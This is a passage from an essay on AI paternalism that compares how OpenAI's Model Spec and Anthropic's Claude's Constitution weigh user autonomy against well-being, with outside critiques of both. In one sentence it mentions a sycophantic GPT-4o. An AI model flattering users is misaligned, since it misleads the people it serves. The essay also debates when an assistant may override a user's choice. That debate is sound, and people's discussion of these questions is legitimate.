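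None of the four entitles the assistant to cancel her salad because its designer believes Model B. But if she is allergic to something in the doughnut, the assistant may delay the order until she confirms that she knows this. Hardly anyone has a reason to reject correcting a possible false belief about a serious danger.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance on how their models should treat users, and neither company relies on a single account of well-being.

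OpenAI's stated approach is close to deferring to users' actual preferences, with better information. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, it aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. To avoid paternalism, it lets users override as many of its instructions as possible, even implicitly.

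The same October update added a section, "Respect real-world ties", which tells models to support people's connections with the wider world and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI placed it at the "root" level, which users can't override, so a lonely user who, after careful thought, wants a chatbot to replace his friends won't get OpenAI's help. The rule looks like an item on an objective list of what is good for people, although OpenAI could also defend it as a precaution against harm, or as a guess about what most people would want on reflection. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers benefit from clearer boundaries.

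Anthropic combines the approaches more openly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks the company's model, Claude, to attend to a user's immediate desires and deeper goals, respect her right to decide matters within her own life, and give weight to her long-term flourishing. It treats her reliance on Claude as acceptable if she "would endorse on reflection" relying on it. For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it.

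They also name goods. Claude may draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom to serve people's long-term well-being without imposing a notion of the good. They take this wisdom to favour honesty, genuine connection and personal growth, and to condemn flattery and the fostering of isolation. This resembles Hausman's appeal to platitudes that nearly everyone accepts. Such wisdom would have counted against the sycophantic GPT-4o, but it gives little guidance on how to serve a customer who wants a salad on Monday and a doughnut on Tuesday.

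Some also dispute that the wisdom is humanity's. A critic writing in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, describes the constitution's values as those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, with the autonomous individual at their centre. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology*, urge Anthropic to tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Such documents have a better claim to wide agreement than one company's text. But they set limits on how a developer may treat people, and were never meant to determine how much a sluggish afternoon should count.

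Publishing the guidance helps with legitimacy, because users can object to a rule only if they know about it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, gives the need for a clear public framework as a reason for having the guidelines. But being able to read a rule does not mean accepting it. OpenAI's early pilot studies of public input involved about 1,000 people, and the company said the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. In September 2025, it made further changes based on public input gathered after those studies. In both cases, OpenAI asked the questions and decided which answers to adopt.
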